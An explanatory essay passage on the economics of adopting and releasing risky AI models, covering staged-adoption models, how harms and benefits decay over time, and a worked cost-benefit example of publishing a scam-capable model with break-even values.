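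### The case for adopting a risky technology slowly

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that society should adopt a powerful but risky technology slowly at first and faster later.

In their model, every industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely, so more industries can safely adopt the new technology, starting with those where misuse would do the least damage.

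Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if one is, an average wait of 20 years. Half of the industries using the technology would be stuck with it. The estimated chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

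Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the damage it can do grows with its power. A harm that starts at H a year and grows at rate g has a negative decay rate, and its present value at discount rate r is H / (r − g). At the 4% discount rate Acemoglu and Lensman use, a permanent harm that starts at 1 a year is worth 1 / 0.014, or 71, if it grows at 2.6% a year, and 1 / 0.002, or 500, if it grows at 3.8%. The benefits grow too, but most of them lie so far ahead that a delay of a few years loses little of their value. This result holds only if the damage is larger than what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

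*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) challenges the assumption that society learns about a technology's danger at the same speed regardless of how many people use it. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm rises with the share of people who have adopted the technology. If they can later give it up, adopting quickly can be right even at an expected loss in the first period, as in the hosted release that lost 1 in its first year. If they can't, someone inclined to adopt fully should hold back somewhat, while someone inclined to refuse may do well to try it on a small scale.

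Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the harm. Laboratories can test whether a model helps with a dangerous recipe, but they can't easily test how millions of people will react to a new social media algorithm, one of Gans's examples. Gans's case for speed is also much stronger for hosted models than for published ones, because it relies on being able to shut the model down.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds two more objections. Rival countries with less reliable safety procedures may go ahead anyway, and a clumsy regulator could push development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. Acemoglu and Lensman say that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse, and that the values their results depend on are very uncertain. Their figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore illustrations,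 and the case for some caution about irreversible steps is stronger than the case for either figure.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by use with learning by waiting. They recommend that a regulator cap how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company is learning. Slowing down also gives society time to reduce the harm. A regulator could cap a hosted model by limiting its number of users, but it couldn't cap a published file, which spreads as fast as people copy it.

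### Where smooth decay misleads

Real benefits often end suddenly. B / (r + d) is still right on average if the failures come at random, but it is wrong when the date is predictable. If the scam model worked perfectly for two years and then became useless because phone companies replaced their messaging system, its benefit would be £3.88 million. A benefit that halved every two years would be worth £5.31 million, because some of it would come after the first two years. Harm can end suddenly too. If the scams continued at full strength for five years and a new defence was certain to stop them all then, the harm would be £4.64 million, which is less than the £5.31 million benefit.

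Harm can also grow before it fades, as more people learn to use a tool. If the harm in the example grew by 10% a year for five years and then halved every ten years, its present value would be £20.3 million, about twice the original figure. If it grew forever at 3% or more, the discounted annual harm would never shrink, so the total would be infinite. An analyst who gets this result has to choose an end date for the calculation and justify it.

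The decay rates are uncertain. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) repeated the measurement on Reddit posts one subject at a time and got very different half-lives.

| Subject of the posts | Half-life of the text as training data |
|---|---|
| History | more than 100 years |
| Technology | 12.8 years |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 years |
| Politics | 4.6 years |
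| World news | 3.0 years |
| Hockey | 2.8 years |

An exponential curve fitted the overall trends best, but individual subjects departed from it. Political posts from October 2012 lost most of their value in 2015, as the next presidential election approached, and the value of hockey posts rose and fell with the season. These half-lives, too, are for training data rather than products, but the differences between subjects are a reason not to apply one subject's rate to another.

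When a decay rate is uncertain, the analyst should calculate the present value for each possible rate and then average the results. Suppose the harm's half-life is equally likely to be 5 years or 20. The present value of the harm is £5.9 million in the first case and £15.5 million in the second, an average of £10.7 million. Averaging the two decay rates first would give £8.6 million, which is a fifth too low, because the slow case contributes most of the harm in later years. The same applies to benefits.

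A single total also hides who gains and who loses. The banks' customers might save money while the victims live in countries where no bank uses the filter. A company that kept the whole benefit as revenue but bore only half the harm would earn £5.31 million and lose £5.03 million, so it would publish the model even though society would be better off without it. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem across an economy, where firms that ignore part of the damage adopt the technology too fast and the most dangerous uses may come first.

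Averages also don't account for how much risk people will accept. The permanent release in the second example has an 80% chance of gaining 20 and a 20% chance of losing 130. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even for models too weak to be dangerous, the case for open weights depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

Finally, a benefit may fall below zero. An outdated scam filter misses new scams and may also block more and more genuine messages. Suppose the filter's yearly value falls along the same kind of curve, but towards a loss of £0.5 million rather than zero. It becomes harmful after about 4.6 years. If the banks switch it off then, it will have been worth £3.3 million. If nobody notices and they run it indefinitely, it will cost them £10 million overall, before counting any harm from scammers. In this case monitoring is valuable even if no one retrains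 the model, because the banks can use it to decide when to switch the filter off.

### What an analyst should report

The values at which the verdict would change are more useful than a single verdict. The table lists them for the scam model, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Quantity | In the example | The release pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Starting benefit for each £1 of starting harm | £2 | more than £3.80 |
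| Half-life of the benefit | 2 years | more than 4.1 years |
| Half-life of the harm | 10 years | less than 4.4 years |
| Years of upkeep at £0.5 million a year | none | more than 3.8 years |
| Time until someone else publishes the same model | never | less than 6.7 years |
| Time until the company withdraws the model and ends the harm | never | less than 6.7 years |
| Discount rate | 3% | more than 21% |

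The analyst should give the evidence and a plausible range for each figure. The starting harm should include what defenders spend to limit it, and the analyst should estimate the wait for a substitute separately for experts and amateurs. The report should also state who will pay for upkeep and for how long, who can withdraw the product, how much of the harm withdrawal would stop, and who gains and who loses.

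For the scam model, the half-life of the harm matters far more than the discount rate. No official discount rate comes near 21%, so the analyst needn't spend long choosing one. But if the evidence allowed a half-life of anything from 4 to 20 years, the harm could range from £4.9 million to £15.5 million, against a benefit of £5.3 million. The company would then need better evidence on the half-life before it could justify publishing.
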